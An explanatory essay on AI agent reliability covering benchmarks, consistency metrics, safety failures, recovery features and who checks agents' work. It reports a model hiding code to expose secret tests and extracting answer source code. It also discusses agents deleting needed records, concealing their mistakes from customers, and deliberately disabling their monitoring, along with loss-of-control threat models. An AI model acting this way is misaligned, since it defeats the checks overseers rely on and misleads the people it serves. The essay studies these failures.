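Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is the right measure for someone who needs one correct proof and can recognise it. Someone who wants an assistant to pay the bills every month needs to know how often all k attempts succeed.

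Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) measured both in *ShellBench*. They wrote 100 everyday tasks modelled on more than 10 million requests to AI assistants, such as choosing a medical appointment or checking a bill. Most tasks come with a large folder of emails, calendars, receipts and saved web pages, some of them out of date. Between 7 and 20 November 2026, twelve models attempted the tasks in five harnesses, three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort. One combination of model and harness did not work, which left 53,100 runs.

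| | One attempt | At least one of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 44.4% | 61.2% | 28.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 75.1% | 48.8% |
| Astra, if all tasks were equally hard and attempts independent | 62.5% | 94.7% | 24.4% |

The last row is a calculation for comparison. Astra's actual results were much less random, because it passed some tasks every time and others never. But it was still quite inconsistent, passing all three attempts on only 65% of the tasks it passed at least once.

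Some of the inconsistency comes from the grading. An AI judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, graded 90 of the tasks. When Koc and colleagues had it grade 40 unchanged answers repeatedly, six of the answers received both a pass and a fail.

The grading was also strict, since an answer had to meet every criterion to pass. In one task, the assistant had to find a restaurant that all the guests could reach, afford and eat at. It chose the right one in 522 of 531 runs but passed in only 152, usually because it did not name the files that settled the budget and timing. The user would still have had a suitable dinner, so the pass rate understates how useful the answers were, although a user who has to check the choice needs to know which files to open.

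The harness made little difference on these ShellBench tasks, with average pass rates between 42.9% and 45.2%. It mattered far more on the ARC-AGI-3 games, but the median ShellBench run took less than three minutes even in the slowest harness, so a harness had less earlier reasoning to preserve.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved much more slowly than accuracy over 24 months of releases. Their overall score averages three properties: consistency (whether repeated runs turn out alike), robustness (whether the agent copes with reworded instructions, rearranged data and tools that fail) and predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results).

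Part of the consistency score comes from the share of runs, p, in which an agent succeeds at a task:

consistency of outcomes = average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks.

An agent that always succeeds at 80 of 100 tasks and always fails at the other 20 scores 1, while one that succeeds 80% of the time at each task scores 0.36. Both succeed 80% of the time overall, but the first is easier to work with because its users can learn which tasks to do themselves.

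This formula also explains some of the slow improvement. A model that always fails at a task scores 1 for it, and a newer model that succeeds half the time scores 0, so progress on hard tasks can lower the consistency score before it raises it. An agent also scores higher if it takes the same actions in the same order on every run, which matters for an audit but not for someone who only needs a good answer. The finding is still a good reason not to infer reliability from accuracy, but it doesn't rule out that the newer models are more dependable. The study first appeared in February 2026, before Astra.

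### Correct work that breaks a rule

An assistant can do a job correctly and still cause harm. In one ShellBench task, a private calendar entry helps the agent choose a clinic appointment, but the agent must not mention the entry in its reply. Koc and colleagues found that 15.7% of all runs failed at least one safety requirement of this kind. Among the runs that met every correctness requirement, 9.9% still failed a safety requirement.

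The most capable models generally failed a safety requirement least often, in 9.4% of runs for Astra, 9.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 12.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. Gemini 4 Carbon came fourth for correct and safe work overall, but its failure rate was 20.6%, more than twice Astra's.

These failures vary in seriousness. On a task about freight bills, 40% of runs recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. On another task, 79.5% of runs failed to make sure someone would collect a child from school. Answers that never mentioned the collection also counted as failures, so some of the "safety" failures are incomplete answers.

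People who checked a sample of the judge's safety verdicts disagreed with 7 of 17 fails and 3 of 84 passes. Passes are so much more common that the two kinds of error roughly cancel out, and at those rates 1,000 verdicts would contain about 25 false alarms and 34 missed failures. The samples are small, but they give no reason to think 15.7% is a large overestimate.

### How strengths mislead users

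People naturally judge an assistant by what they have seen it do. Morris and colleagues warn that users who see a model excel at some tasks may overestimate how well it performs on those it does worst, and trust it too much.

The 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, which gave the "jagged frontier" its name, showed that using a model for a task beyond its abilities can make people's work worse. Some of the 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants in the experiment used GPT-4, and others worked without AI. On 18 tasks within GPT-4's abilities, such as developing an idea for a new shoe, the consultants with AI completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% higher. The researchers chose another task to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. The spreadsheet for this task suggested one answer, but details in the interview notes pointed to a different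 one. Consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to get this task right than those without it.

Current models would probably solve that business case, so the result is weak evidence of their limits. It is better evidence of how people use AI. The consultants who used it did worse than they would have without it, presumably because a plausible answer made them less likely to look for the flaw.

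Experience with a model corrects such misjudgements slowly. An assistant that fails one time in ten has a 12% chance of getting all of its first 20 jobs right, and users can learn little from those jobs about how it will do at a different kind of work. Warnings from the model when it was likely to fail would help more. Rabanser and colleagues name predictability as one of the two properties that most need research, and Morris and colleagues suggest that a model asked to do something it is bad at could add a warning or recommend another model.

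### When an agent has to recover

When an agent deletes the wrong files, the user can try to undo the change or resume from a saved point. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) surveyed public reports about such features in 50 systems: 26 harnesses for programming agents, 12 systems that keep agents running for long periods and 12 research systems. Of 128 reports of real use, 19 describe a full recovery, 54 a partial recovery and 45 a failure. Resuming from a saved point led to full recovery in 1 of 27 reports, and undoing changes in 1 of 15.

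These figures are not success rates, because people rarely write a report when a feature works. Suppose users undo an agent's changes 10,000 times and it works 99% of the time. If users report half of the 100 failures and one in 1,000 of the successes, there will be 50 reports of failure and about 10 of success. About 17% of the reports will describe a success, close to the 15% of reports in the survey that describe a full recovery. User reports also can't show whether a feature is getting better, since more reports may only mean more users.

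They do show that recovery features in many different products sometimes fail when people need them. The survey's other main finding, which does not depend on what users chose to report, is that none of the harnesses can automatically compensate for an agent's actions in the outside world. Restoring a folder does not unsend an email or cancel a hotel booking. Some research systems are designed to compensate for such actions, but Hapuarachchi found no reports of anyone using them in practice.

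Undoing an error may not be enough either. *SecondChance* (2026) tests how agents recover from mistakes in settings such as airline and shop customer service. To recover fully, an agent must correct the error, finish what the customer wanted and tell the customer about the mistake. An agent that cancels the wrong flight and rebooks the passenger without telling them does not meet this standard. The passenger may already have made other plans because of the cancellation.

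### Who has to do the checking?

When answers can be checked easily and accurately, a model's breadth can make up for its weak judgement. Fifty bad approaches to a proof don't matter if Lean accepts the 51st. On the everyday tasks in ShellBench, someone who let Astra try three times and could always recognise a correct answer would get one 75.1% of the time, compared with 62.5% for a single attempt.

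A checker also makes cheaper models more attractive. Koc and colleagues estimate that a run costs $0.19 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $1.10 with Astra, although the two models' pass rates are nearly the same. A user could run Sol five times for the price of one run with Astra.

When a person has to do the checking, their time becomes the main cost. Suppose a task takes someone an hour, and they do it themselves whenever the model fails. Using the model saves time on average only if

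time to check < chance that the model succeeds × time to do the task.

At Astra's success rate of 62.5%, checking has to take less than 37.5 minutes. A person can check a timetable for clashes in much less time, but checking a summary of 900 pages might mean reading most of them. The formula also assumes the person notices every error, but the consultants' results suggest people often don't.

A model can also use powerful search to get past a checker. On METR's tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes found ways to pass without doing the work. METR reports that the model hid code in some submissions to reveal the secret tests, and on another task extracted the source code that gave the expected answer. A program that reliably grades honest work may therefore fail when a model looks for loopholes, and each further attempt gives the model another chance to find one.

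Where no checker exists, someone has to judge whether the work is going in the right direction and catch errors before they do harm. The society organising the river ecology conference still has to decide what the conference is for. It should also read the 300 emails before the agent sends them, because they can't be recalled afterwards.

The division of work between people and models can change. Claude Opus 5.5 beat recruited experts at choosing experiments, which once looked like a job for people, on tasks where every experiment returned a score. In fields where feedback is quick and accurate, people may soon have little reason to make such choices themselves. Decisions whose results take years to appear are harder to hand over, because nobody can tell in time whether the model is choosing well.

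### Accidents or control

Morris and colleagues describe two opposite ways in which an uneven profile could affect safety. They call the first the "Golem problem". A model with superhuman skill in a narrow field but little common sense might follow its instructions without foreseeing the consequences. For instance, an agent that is excellent at coding but poor at understanding its situation could speed up a company's database by deleting records that the staff still need. Its coding skill makes the accident worse, because a less capable agent might not have managed to delete them.

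The second possibility is that the gaps make a model less dangerous. Complex harmful plans usually require several abilities. A model with all of them could carry out such a plan alone, but a model that lacks one depends on people to fill the gap, and those people have a chance to notice what it is doing and stop it.

A more even profile could reduce the risk of accidents with a model while increasing the risk of losing control of it, so a falling jaggedness index would not be good or bad news in itself. A gap in a model's abilities protects against loss of control only while the gap lasts. The gap in computer security has already shrunk. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest test network without human help. A model that reads pictures badly could still do great damage using only text and code.

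The kind of accident matters too. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail in consistent ways or erratic ones. They ran models at least 30 times on most questions and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

A model's error consists of bias, which stays the same from run to run, and variance, which changes. "Error-incoherence" is the variance divided by the total error.

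For programming tasks, the researchers recorded which tests each solution passed. Suppose there are ten tests and an agent fails the same two every time. Its error is 0.2, all of it bias, so its incoherence is 0. Another agent fails two tests at random in each run. It passes any given test 80% of the time, so its bias² is 0.2² = 0.04, its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and its incoherence is 0.16 / 0.2 = 80%. Comparing several runs would reveal the second agent's errors, because the runs would disagree, but not the first agent's, which are the same every time.

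The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more erratic their failures became. Harder tasks usually take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more erratic even though they were about as accurate. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest, although that second trend was noisy. Combining several attempts made the models less erratic, as did allowing more reasoning.

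Hägele and colleagues infer that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This inference calls for caution, partly because the models they tested, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, date from 2025. Incoherence is also the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model makes fewer erratic mistakes in total. For example, if bias² falls from 0.10 to 0.01 and variance from 0.10 to 0.04, incoherence rises from 50% to 80%.

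An agent can vary between runs without being confused within any of them. If an agent did its job properly 29 times and on the thirtieth carried out a careful plan to disable its monitoring, the measure would count that run almost entirely as variance, even though the plan was deliberate. Repeating the task a few times beforehand would probably not have revealed the plan.
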